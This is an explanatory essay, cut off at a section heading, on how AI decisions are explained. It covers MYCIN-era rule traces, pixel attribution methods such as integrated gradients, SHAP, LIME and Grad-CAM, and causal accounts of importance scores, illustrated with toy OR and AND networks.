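Long before deep learning, some AI programs, called expert systems, could show users every step of their reasoning. They applied rules that their developers had collected from human specialists.

MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics, is the best-known example. When it asked a question, the user could type WHY to see the rule behind it, and type WHY again for the next rule. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asked whether a patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The user typed WHY three times. The first answer was that this would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed, the second was that immunosuppression would help determine whether the patient had received steroids,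 and the third was that steroids would be evidence for *E. coli* or two other bacteria as the cause of the meningitis.

A person can read this causal chain in a minute, and it uses words doctors already use. Clancey tried to teach medical students with it through a program called GUIDON, and was surprised at how little it helped them.

MYCIN's printouts of its steps left out the reasons for its rules. For example, one rule advised against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug binds to growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule without this information, so no printout could include it. The printouts also didn't explain the order of MYCIN's questions. MYCIN tried rules in the order in which developers had entered them, so it often asked one question before another only because one rule had a lower number.

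Clancey also found that adding causes has no natural stopping point. Explaining the tetracycline rule leads to tooth discolouration, then to how the drug binds to bone, and soon to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey concluded that explainers must decide which steps to include based on the listener's purpose and prior knowledge, and that a satisfying explanation connects with something the listener already knows. To demonstrate this, Clancey's group wrote a program that restated 40 of MYCIN's meningitis rules as steps in the usual course of an infection, in which a germ enters the body, travels, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule about alcoholism, it explained that drinking weakens the body's defences and can let germs from the mouth reach the lungs.

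In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout found similar problems with the Digitalis Advisor, a program that helped doctors choose doses of a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In the spring of 1979, medical students and fellows tried the program and asked questions aloud, and Swartout tried to answer them. When one asked why it recommended a temporary reduction, Swartout could explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program could describe what it had done but could not give such reasons. Swartout compares it to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

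The program's printouts also contained too much detail. An account of how it had allowed for a thyroid condition included steps that added the condition to one list and removed it from another. These steps were only record-keeping, and Swartout thought they were more likely to confuse a physician than to help. Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advice program from medical facts and general principles and recorded how it had done so. It could then use this record to justify each step to the user.

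Swartout's trials were informal, and he did not analyze them formally. But together with Clancey's experience, they suggest that a short, readable trace may still fail to explain. They support only part of the case for reduced accounts. Leaving out the record-keeping would have helped Swartout's users, but they and Clancey's students mainly lacked medical knowledge that was not in the chain, so no selection from the chain could have supplied it. Similarly, a heatmap of a mammogram may show where the network was sensitive but can't explain why dense tissue matters.

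In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) looked back on the justifications given for rules in the 1970s. He described them as after-the-fact rationales that help people see why someone wrote a rule and how to improve it, but do not prove the rule correct.

### Whether one can select causes without knowing them all

Miller describes explaining as identifying the causes of an event and then choosing a few of them. If nobody has identified the causes, the choice is a guess. For example, a person who says that the program labeled the animal a spider because of its eight legs can't rule out that it responded to a web in the background. Interpretation as Erasmus and colleagues define it also needs a fuller account to begin with, so if Páez is right that nobody can give the true explanation of a deep network's decision, there is nothing to interpret in this sense.

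Lipton's reply, which Miller relies on, is that one can answer a contrastive question completely by knowing only what differs between the two cases, without knowing all the causes of either. Someone with no access to AND's weights can run it on the white image and get 1, then run it on (1,0) and get 0. Only the second pixel has changed, so the second pixel made the difference. Distillation also needs only the network's outputs.

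This is a good reply when the two cases are close together. Lipton himself requires the fact and the foil in a sensible contrast to have largely similar histories. When they don't, knowing the differences isn't enough. The white and black images differ in both pixels, and OR gives 1 for one and 0 for the other. To learn that either pixel alone is enough for an output of 1, we would have to run the two images with one white pixel and one black. That is easy with two pixels, but a photograph of a dog and one of a bear may differ in nearly all of their 50,176 pixels, and there are far too many possible mixtures of the two to try.

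The reply also depends on being able to run the network for every comparison. A developer who can do this to test a suspected cause has good grounds for naming it, even without tracing the causal chain. But a rejected loan applicant who can't query the bank's model has to trust the bank's choice of which cause to name.

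## How importance scores for pixels are calculated

Testing every mixture of two photographs to find which pixels change a network's output is infeasible, so researchers in explainable AI choose pixels with a formula that gives each one an importance score. The best-known formulas come from seven papers published between 2013 and 2017.

OR and AND are a good test of importance scores, because OR needs only one white pixel and AND needs both. Ideally, the scores would reflect this difference.

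### Gradient saliency

The simplest score is a slope. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight tells us how important the pixel is. A deep network isn't linear, but very close to any one image a linear model approximates it well, and the weights of that model are the slopes of the class score S with respect to the pixels:

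score of pixel i = |∂S/∂x_i|

To compute the scores, we run the network on the image and then run backpropagation once. This is the same algorithm used in training, except that it gives slopes for the pixels instead of the weights. A colour pixel has three slopes, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest in absolute value.

A high score means that a small change to the pixel changes the class score a lot. For the white image, both pixels score 1 for AND and 0 for OR. The OR scores are 0 because the total brightness is 2, so a tiny change to either pixel leaves the total far above the cap of 1.

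Researchers call this flatness saturation. Zero is the correct slope, but it is a poor explanation of why OR gave 1 and not 0, since the white and black images differ only in their pixels.

Simonyan and colleagues also used their maps to locate objects in photographs. They took the highest-scoring 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the lowest-scoring 30% as samples of the background. Because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they then used a colour-based program to classify the remaining pixels. Their error rate in a 2013 contest was 46.4%, which is respectable for a network trained only on image labels, without object locations. The winner's error rate was 29.9%.

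### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a classifier was recognising an object or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In general:

score of a patch = f(image) − f(image with the patch covered)

In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the face was hidden and a ball was still visible, the network's most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest response in a late layer was to some lettering, but covering a wheel harmed the classification most.

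A patch's score is the amount the output falls when we cover only that patch. If we cover one pixel of the white image with black, OR still outputs 1, so both its scores are 0. AND's output falls from 1 to 0, so both its scores are 1. These scores match the gradients on the white image, but not on every image. On the grey image (0.6, 0.6), OR's gradients are still 0, but covering either pixel lowers the output by 0.4.

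The result also depends on the size and colour of the patch. A patch that covers both pixels scores 1 in both networks. If we cover a pixel with mid-grey instead of black, its score in the AND network drops to 0.5.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, work backwards from the output. They call the output's value its relevance, and each unit passes its relevance back to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If unit i has value x_i and feeds unit j through weight w_ij, then:

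share of i = relevance of j × (x_i·w_ij) / z_j

Here z_j is unit j's total, including its bias. A unit's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives, and this repeats back to the pixels. A positive score counts as evidence for the class and a negative one as evidence against it. Relevance is meant to be conserved, so that the pixels' scores add up to the output.

Biases can make the pixel scores add up to more or less than the output, as Bach and colleagues point out. In AND, the hidden unit has a relevance of 1. Each pixel contributes 1 to the unit's total, which is also 1 because the bias subtracts 1, so each pixel receives all of the relevance and the scores add up to 2. In OR, the output step adds a bias of 1 to a hidden value of 0, so all of the relevance goes to the bias and both pixels score 0.

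Bach and colleagues mention redistributing the bias's share of the relevance to the unit's inputs as one remedy. If we divide it equally, each input gets 0.5 in both networks. Another version of the method treats positive and negative contributions separately and lets the user weight them. If we use only the positive ones, each input gets 0 in OR and 0.5 in AND. A third version adds a small constant to z_j because the shares can become enormous when z_j is close to zero, but some of the relevance is then lost.

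So one method gives three different pairs of results for these two networks, depending on a choice that most readers of a heatmap are never told about. Bach and colleagues define the method as a set of constraints that many formulas can meet, so this variation isn't a misuse of it.

### Integrated gradients and the axioms behind it

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation by looking at more than one image. They choose a baseline, which is a reference input such as a black image, and move in a straight line from it to the real image. Along the way they collect the slopes:

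score of pixel i = (x_i − b_i) × average of ∂f/∂x_i along the line from b to x

In practice, the average is taken over 20 to 300 evenly spaced steps. The score is the pixel's share of the change in output as the whole image fades in from the baseline.

For the white image and a black baseline, the images along the line are (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.2) and so on. OR's slopes are 1 until the pixels reach 0.5, where their sum reaches the cap, and 0 after that. AND's slopes are 0 until 0.5 and 1 after it. The average slope is 0.5 in both cases, so both pixels score 0.5 in both networks, even though the networks respond in opposite halves of the line.

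Sundararajan and colleagues chose the method for its mathematical properties because they didn't trust experiments to settle the matter. When a heatmap looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies with the network or with the heatmap. They list properties, called axioms, that they think a scoring method should have:

- Sensitivity: if the image differs from the baseline in one pixel and the output differs too, that pixel's score is not zero. Gradients fail this, as a one-pixel version of OR shows.
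- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline.
- Dummy: a pixel that never affects the output gets 0.
- Linearity: if a network is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: two pixels that play the same role and have the same values get the same score.

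*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that linearity is useful for models that vote, because the scores of the group are then the weighted sum of the members' scores. Linearity also constrains the scores of our two networks. The outputs of OR and AND always add up to the total brightness, x1 + x2, for which the scores at the white image are 1 and 1. Under any linear method, each pixel's scores in the two networks must therefore add up to 1.

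Sundararajan and colleagues show that layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, can produce different scores for two equivalent networks. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes the same criticism. But in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that the standard rules for relevance propagation do satisfy implementation invariance, the requirement that equivalent networks get the same scores, at least for some kinds of network.

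The disagreement is probably about which rule is meant. The network ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) gives the same output as OR for every image but has two hidden units. The basic rule gives both pixels a score of 0 in both networks. The rule that keeps only positive contributions gives both pixels 0 in the OR network and 0.5 in the rewritten one.

An earlier theorem about dividing the cost of a shared project among its users shows that only "path methods" satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, dummy and linearity together. These methods integrate the slopes of the network's output along a path from the baseline to the image. The path need not be straight. For example, we could brighten the first pixel all the way and then the second, which would give OR scores of 1 and 0, and AND scores of 0 and 1. Those scores distinguish the networks, but they treat two interchangeable pixels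 differently only because of the order we picked. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always respects symmetry.

Sundararajan and colleagues used the method to find a design fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a given protein, after noticing that atoms with different neighbours were getting identical scores. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the scores highlighted sensible trigger phrases such as "how many", but also the name "charles", which the network had learned to treat as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

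### Shapley values and SHAP

The other way to be fair to both pixels is to try every order and take the average. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed this in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. With pixels as the players, v(S) is the output when only the pixels in the set S are present, n is the number of pixels, and:

score of pixel i = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

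The first bracket is the proportion of all pixel orderings in which exactly the members of S come before pixel i. The second is the change in output from adding pixel i to S. The score is therefore the average change in output from adding pixel i, over all orderings of the pixels.

If absent pixels are black, the first pixel added in OR raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. In AND, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each pixel comes first in half the orders, so both pixels again score 0.5 in each network.

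Shapley values and integrated gradients can give the same pixel different scores. For the image (1, 0.5), AND outputs 0.5. Integrated gradients splits this into 1/3 for the white pixel and 1/6 for the grey one, while the Shapley values are 1/4 each. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case and concede that preferring one result seems "somewhat subjective".

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made Shapley values popular in machine learning under the name SHAP. They observe that six existing methods, including DeepLIFT and relevance propagation, all stand in for the network with a model of the same simple form:

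g = φ0 + φ1·z1 + φ2·z2 + …

Each z is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is missing, and each φ is that feature's score. The scores must have three properties. They must add up to the model's output (local accuracy), and a feature that is missing from the input must get a score of 0 (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall (consistency). For a given definition of "missing", only the Shapley values have all three properties.

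The scores depend heavily on how v(S) is defined. In SHAP, v(S) is the average output over inputs that share the known features, and the scores are measured from φ0, the average output over all inputs. Suppose a network copies the first pixel of a two-pixel image, f = x1, and the images are all black or all white, equally often. If we know the second pixel is white, we can infer that the first is white too, so SHAP as defined gives each pixel of the white image 0.25, even though the network never uses the second.

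Most SHAP software treats the features as independent, which gives scores of 0.5 and 0. Sarpong and Commey report that specialists disagree over which version to prefer. The independent version tests the network on mixed images that it would never receive in practice, and the other version assigns importance to features that the network doesn't use.

Shapley values also take a lot of computation. An exact calculation needs the network's output for every possible set of present pixels, and for a photograph of 50,176 pixels the number of such sets has about 15,000 digits. Programs therefore sample a small fraction of the sets and usually treat whole patches of pixels as single features.

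### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had already proposed fitting a simple model to a complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. Their method, LIME, works for any classifier because it needs only the outputs. For an image, it goes as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies with randomly chosen patches replaced by the average colour of their neighbours.
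3. Run the network on each copy.
4. Fit a linear model g that predicts the output from which patches are present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

The fit makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ over copies of π(copy) × [f(copy) − g(copy)]² + Ω(g)

π is the weight for resemblance and Ω is a penalty that keeps g simple. A patch's score is its coefficient in g, or roughly how much its presence raises the output among images similar to this one.

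We can try the method on the small networks by dropping the penalty, covering pixels with black, and halving a copy's weight for each covered pixel. There are only four possible copies. The best fit gives each pixel a score of 1/3 for OR and 2/3 for AND. The AND scores are higher, as they should be, but the fitted model predicts an output of 10/9 for OR and 8/9 for AND at the white image, when the true output is 1 for both.

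The scores also depend on which copies we count as similar to the original image. If we ignore the all-black copy, each pixel scores 0 for OR and 1 for AND, the same as with occlusion. If we weight all four copies equally, every score is 0.5. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are guesswork, and they derive the weights that make the same procedure compute Shapley values. These weights force g to match the model's output exactly for the full image and the fully covered one.

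### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method for convolutional networks that produces a coarse map of regions. The last convolutional layer of such a network holds a stack of feature maps, each a small grid that records where in the image one filter responded. Where A_k is the k-th map and f the class score, the formula is:

weight of map k = average over the grid of ∂f/∂A_k

score of a grid cell = ReLU(Σ over k of weight of map k × value of A_k at the cell)

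The final ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and the program enlarges the grid to fit the image. In ResNet-18, the grid is 7 by 7, so each cell stands for a block of 32 by 32 pixels. A high score marks a cell with strong responses from filters that, on average across the image, raise the class's score.

Our two networks have no convolutional layers, but we can treat their two pixels as a single feature map. Grad-CAM then gives 0 and 0 for OR, and 1 and 1 for AND, like the gradient. Averaging over the grid can also assign importance to the wrong pixels. For the network that copies the first pixel, the slopes are 1 and 0, so averaging gives both pixels 0.5. A later method, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and would give 1 and 0.

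### What the scores cannot tell apart

Here are the results for the white image, with black as the comparison wherever a method needs one.

| Method | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| LIME, weight halved per covered pixel | 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3 |
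| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values have the strongest mathematical justification of the methods in the table, yet they give the two pixels the same scores whether the network needs both (AND) or only one (OR). Any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry must do this, because completeness requires the two scores to add up to 1 and symmetry requires them to be equal. Each pixel therefore gets 0.5 in both networks.

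Gradients and occlusion give OR and AND different scores, but they give OR the same scores as a network that always outputs 1. AND's two scores of 1 add up to twice its output, so we can't read them as shares of that output.

Each score is correct for the quantity its formula defines, but reading a score of 0.5 as "this pixel was half responsible" can mislead people about what would happen if the pixel changed. Changing the pixel would not affect the output in OR, but would reduce it to zero in AND.

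### How the baseline changes the score

With integrated gradients, a different baseline can separate the two networks after all. These are the scores for the same white image:

| Baseline | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| One white pixel (1, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The rows use the same network and image but different comparisons. Relative to mid-grey, for example, there is nothing to explain about OR's output, because OR already outputs 1 for the grey image.

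Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that conveys a complete absence of signal and gives an output near zero. A near-zero output isn't enough by itself, because a very slight alteration to a picture of a microscope can make the network's score for "elephant" zero. If that picture were the baseline, the importance scores would partly reflect the alteration. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition and note that random noise would also qualify.

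A serious drawback of a black baseline is that black pixels always score 0, however much the network depends on them, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. For example, OR's hidden unit responds to missing light, so it has its highest value, 1, on the black image. With a black baseline, both pixels of that image score 0, while with a white baseline they score 0.5 each. Sarpong and Commey consider black almost always the wrong baseline for images and prefer a blurred or average image. They cite work showing that switching from a black baseline to an average one can reverse the sign of most scores. Another option is to average the results over many baselines drawn from the training images.

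Other methods have their own version of the baseline, such as the colour of the square in occlusion or the treatment of missing features in SHAP. Sarpong and Commey sort attribution methods into four groups: Shapley methods, path methods such as integrated gradients, gradient and backpropagation methods (in which they include Grad-CAM), and perturbation methods such as occlusion and LIME. They argue that the methods differ in how each makes up to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with, which path to follow, which altered inputs to try, and what quantity to conserve in the backward pass.

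They conclude that every scoring method makes assumptions, and that a heatmap means little unless its maker states them. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. On their view, we can learn something about the network from such disagreement only if the methods make the same assumptions.

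### What a heatmap leaves out

Even when every assumption is stated, a heatmap gives only one number per pixel, so it can't show interactions between pixels, such as whether the network combines them with OR or AND. Sundararajan and colleagues say in their conclusion that they have not addressed interactions between features or the logic the network uses.

Researchers have since devised scores for pairs of features. For two pixels, the calculation is:

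interaction = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

This gives −1 for OR, where either pixel is enough, and +1 for AND, where both are needed, so one extra number resolves the ambiguity here. But a photograph of 50,176 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs, too many to show as colours on an image, and a real network may also depend on combinations of three or more pixels, possibly thousands.

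Pixel heatmaps also leave out the intermediate steps. At the white image, the hidden unit is 0 in the OR network and 1 in the AND network, but no pixel heatmap shows either value. Some methods, such as conductance, do score hidden units. Conductance applies integrated gradients to the units in a layer, and their scores add up to the change in output. Since each of our networks has a single hidden unit, that unit would get a score of 1 in both, so we still could not tell the networks apart.

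Colouring the scores removes further information. Simonyan and colleagues take absolute values, which hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score. Bach and colleagues divide all the scores by the largest one, so the strongest pixel always gets the strongest colour. They warn that this can make weak evidence look important when the image doesn't contain the class. With this scaling, LIME's scores of 1/3 for OR and 2/3 for AND would produce the same picture.

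A heatmap also doesn't show which question it answers. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" call for different maps, and that fur texture might answer the second but be irrelevant to why the network chose "dog" over "cat". Most methods produce a map for a single class. Miller found the same problem of the missing foil in everyday explanations, but a person can be asked which comparison they had in mind.

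The most serious omission from a saliency map is what the network detected in the highlighted region. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that these maps show which part of an image a network uses but not how it uses it. If a heatmap highlights a dog's face, the network may have responded to the eyes, the fur, the outline of the head or a pattern that has no name. It may even have used the same region as evidence for several classes.

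People tend to supply their own interpretation of importance scores. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found high scores on a few spots that looked like lesions, with positive scores around the edges and negative ones inside. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of the lesion. This is a reasonable guess, but the scores would look the same if the network were responding to a sharp change in brightness, whether or not a lesion had caused it. Testing which explanation is right would require showing the network edges without lesions.

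## Whether an importance score names a cause

Showing a network edges without lesions tests whether the lesion or only the edge causes its response. Most people who look at a heatmap have a causal question too, since they want to know whether the network gave its answer because of the highlighted pixels. On Woodward's account, a cause is something whose manipulation would change the effect, so every causal claim is tied to a particular change. For example, the second pixel of the white image is a cause of AND's output because turning it black lowers the output.

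### The output and the world

A pixel could be a cause of the network's output, or it could be causally linked to what the network is meant to predict. Suppose a network estimates from a chest X-ray whether a patient has pneumonia. Painting a pale patch onto the image may raise the output, which makes the patch a cause of the output but not of the illness. When a patient does have pneumonia, the illness can produce such a patch on the X-ray.

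Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give each feature two variables, one for the true feature of the object and one for the number fed into the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but an experimenter can change the number without changing the true feature. When Janzing and colleagues call the inputs causes, they mean causes of the output of this "technical input / output system", whatever the causal relations outside the computer.

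*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) criticises methods that ignore how a change in one real feature may change another. This matters to anyone who wants to act on an importance score. A loan applicant who finds a better-paid job may also build up savings and pay off debts, so editing the income box and rerunning the bank's model doesn't show how the job would affect the application. The paper proposes scores that measure a feature's total effect and split it into a direct part and a part that works through other features. Computing them requires knowing how the features affect each other in the world, which the network doesn't contain.

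### The case for a causal reading

Anyone who has a network can set its inputs to whatever values they like, which is the main reason for thinking that importance scores are causal. Janzing and colleagues build their argument on the difference between observing a value and setting it. Suppose a hidden common cause makes three inputs rise and fall together. If we look only at cases where the first input is high, the other two are usually high as well, and the output reflects all three. If we set the first input to a high value ourselves, the others keep their usual spread, and any change in the average output is due to the first. With T as the set of inputs that we fix at their values in the current image:

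average output under do(T) = average of f(fixed inputs, other inputs drawn from their usual joint distribution)

SHAP software computes this average when it treats features as independent. Lundberg and Lee presented it as a convenient approximation to the average over inputs that share the known values. Janzing and colleagues argue that it is the right quantity and that using the average over inputs that share the known values is a mistake. For the network that copies only the first pixel, their example, Lundberg and Lee's definition gives the unused second pixel a positive score. The interventional average gives it 0, which is correct because changing that pixel never changes the output.

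They also compared the two versions numerically on linear models, some of them built from smartphone motion recordings. They defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The interventional scores came closer to this product, but that is weaker evidence than it looks, because for a linear model the interventional Shapley value equals the product exactly and its only errors come from sampling.

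Others have made similar claims for other scores. Karimi mentions that some researchers, including Chattopadhyay and colleagues in 2019, read attributions as estimates of the causal effects of individual inputs. Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, start from the economist Clive Granger's definition, under which x causes y if we can predict y better with all available information than with all of it except x. Granger assumed that no relevant variable is missing and that x comes before y. Economists can rarely check either assumption, but Schwab and Karlen point out that both hold for a trained network, because its inputs always come before its output and, on deterministic hardware, no other variables affect the output.

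Their score is the rise in the network's error when they mask a feature, rescaled so that the scores add up to 1. Suppose the correct answer for the white image is 1. In AND, blacking out either pixel raises the squared error from 0 to 1, so each pixel scores 0.5 after rescaling. In OR, blacking out either pixel alone leaves the error at 0, so the rescaling divides zero by zero.

### What the scores estimate

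Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, are less willing to call importance scores causal. They use Pearl's "ladder", which ranks questions by the evidence they need. On the lowest rung are questions of association, about what tends to go with what. Above it are questions of intervention, about what happens if we change something, and at the top are counterfactual questions, about what would have happened in this very case. They then list what each family of methods implicitly estimates:

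| Methods | What they estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Importance scores, such as saliency, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME | Sensitivity of the output near one input, or a feature's contribution relative to a baseline the analyst chose | Gradients or artificial changes to the input |
| Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal values | Whether a concept can be read off those values | Labelled examples and correlations |
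| Interventions on hidden units | The effect of replacing particular internal values | Controlled interventions |
| Decompositions, which rewrite internal values as combinations of learned patterns | The patterns that best meet a mathematical objective | Accuracy in reconstructing the values |
| Methods with proofs that a structure is recoverable | The structure, up to differences that the evidence cannot settle | Interventions, varied data or built-in assumptions |

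Joshi and colleagues call the evidence behind importance scores "associational throughout", because nobody intervenes on the process that generates the data. Janzing and colleagues would agree that nobody does, but would add that explaining the network's output doesn't require it. On Joshi and colleagues' version of the causal ladder, changing a language model's prompt and watching the output counts as an intervention, and so does covering part of a photograph. A gradient also gives the effect of a very small intervention. The evidence is therefore associational only when it is used to support claims about the world.

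Their description of what the scores estimate is more useful, especially the part about the analyst's baseline. Causal claims always involve a contrast, so having a baseline is not a defect in itself. It becomes a problem when readers don't know which contrast the analyst chose, or aren't interested in it. For example, few people who ask why a network labelled a photograph "dog" want to know how the photograph differs from an all-black image.

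In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of networks. Roughly half were worded so that readers could take them as stronger causal claims than the evidence supported.

### Altered images

An intervention on an image can produce an input unlike any in the network's training data. If the output falls when a grey square covers a dog's face, the square itself may cause part of the fall. The average that Janzing and colleagues defend has the same weakness, because computing it involves running the network on mixed images that may never occur in practice.

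This makes the score a doubtful guide to how the network treats ordinary images, but the score is still causal because the network does respond to the mixed images in that way.

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that the worry is overstated for photographs. Objects often block the view of other objects, so a partly covered picture is a valid input. They add that covering some pixels doesn't change the rest, because pixels don't cause one another, although their values are strongly correlated. This is a good reason to think that an intervention on pixels can be surgical in Woodward's sense, but a weaker reason to expect that a network trained on ordinary photographs will handle a large grey square sensibly.

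Another option is to replace part of an image with something realistic. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, do this with Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the type of bird is correlated with a land or water background. They keep the bird, change only the background, and measure how far the score for the predicted class falls, discarding pairs in which the edit failed or left obvious traces. This gives better evidence that the background affects the output than covering it with a grey square would. However, the method requires a convincing way to replace the background, and someone has to suspect the background first. A heatmap requires no such suspicion, which is part of its appeal.

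### When either pixel would have been enough

Even if we ignore these practical problems, the OR network at (1,1) is difficult for a simple causal test. Blacking out either pixel alone leaves the output at 1, so neither is a cause by the test "would the output have been different without it?". But the output is 1 only because there are white pixels, and once one pixel is dark, the other decides the output.

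Philosophers call this overdetermination. The usual example is two rocks that hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. It seems wrong to conclude that neither rock broke the window.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of "actual cause" in 2005 that deals with such cases. Roughly, the first pixel's being white is a cause of the output if the output would depend on the first pixel after some suitable change to the other variables. Further conditions restrict which changes are suitable. In OR, turning the second pixel black is a suitable change, so the first pixel is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second.

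Halpern revised the definition in 2015, and Chockler and colleagues use the newer version. It says that a set of variables, at their actual values, is a cause of an outcome if:

1. the variables had those values and the outcome happened;
2. some other values for these variables would have prevented the outcome, possibly while we hold certain other variables at their actual values;
3. no smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

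In AND, each pixel is a cause on its own. In OR, neither pixel is a cause on its own under the revised definition, because the other stays white when one is changed. The two pixels together are the cause, and each is part of it.

Hana Chockler and Halpern had already proposed grading causes by their degree of responsibility in 2004. In the simplest cases, it is 1 divided by the smallest number of variables, counting the one in question, that would have to change to alter the outcome. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, one voter's switch would change the result only after five others had switched, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each winning voter has a responsibility of 1. Likewise, each pixel of the white image has a responsibility of 1/2 in OR and 1 in AND. Both versions of the definition give these values.

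| Network, at the white image | Occlusion, one pixel at a time | Shapley value | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| AND | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| Always outputs 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Of these measures, only responsibility distinguishes all three networks. It doesn't satisfy completeness, since its scores for AND add up to 2, but there is no reason to expect causes' scores to add up to a fixed total, because if an output needs both pixels, each is fully necessary.

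A responsibility of 1/2 still doesn't reveal the network's logic. If a network outputs 1 when at least two of three pixels are white, each pixel in an all-white image also has a responsibility of 1/2.

### The smallest sets of pixels that suffice

Chockler and colleagues have turned this theory into ReX, a tool for explaining image classifiers. They treat each pixel as a variable that is either visible or masked, and the outcome is whether the network still gives the original class. They define an explanation as a minimal sufficient set of pixels. These pixels are enough to produce the original class when all the others are masked, and we can't remove any of them without losing that class. With black as the mask, OR has two explanations for the white image, each a single pixel, while AND has one, consisting of both pixels.

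ReX ranks pixels by "sufficient responsibility", which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the pixel. This gives each pixel 1 in OR and 1/2 in AND, the reverse of the ordinary responsibility scores. Ordinary responsibility is based on how many pixels have to go dark, starting from the white image, before the output changes. ReX starts from the fully masked image and counts how many pixels have to be visible before the original class returns. Both scores are correct, but someone told that a pixel has "responsibility 1" needs to know whether that means the pixel was necessary or sufficient.

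Finding exact explanations is infeasible for real images. Chockler and colleagues prove that even checking whether a given set of pixels is an explanation is co-NP-complete, a class of problems with no known efficient general method. ReX therefore approximates an explanation by cutting the image into four random rectangles, running the network on every combination of them, and then subdividing the rectangles that matter. It repeats this from 20 random starting points by default and ranks the pixels by the averaged results. Finally, it reveals pixels from the top of the ranking until the network outputs the original class again.

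With a 50-layer ResNet and ImageNet photographs, the sets ReX found covered 3.3% of the image on average. When Chockler and colleagues applied the same last step to rankings from other methods, the sets covered 4.9% for Grad-CAM, 6.5% for LIME and 41% for integrated gradients. This comparison favours ReX, because the other methods were never meant to find small sufficient sets. The figures also depend on the network, as ReX needed 17% of the image on a vision transformer, another kind of image classifier.

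Some real photographs are like OR. In one picture of a starfish, ReX found four separate sets of pixels, each enough for the network to answer "starfish". In a picture of a bus with a person standing in front of it, part of the rear tyre was enough on its own. Naming any one sufficient set as the cause would leave out the others.

Sufficiency also depends on the mask. If we mask OR's pixels with white instead of black, the output is 1 even when every pixel is masked, so the only explanation is the empty set. A stricter definition would require the chosen pixels to be sufficient whatever the rest of the image contains. Chockler and colleagues rejected this definition because it gives much less intuitive results for images.

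### A pixel that matters only to the network

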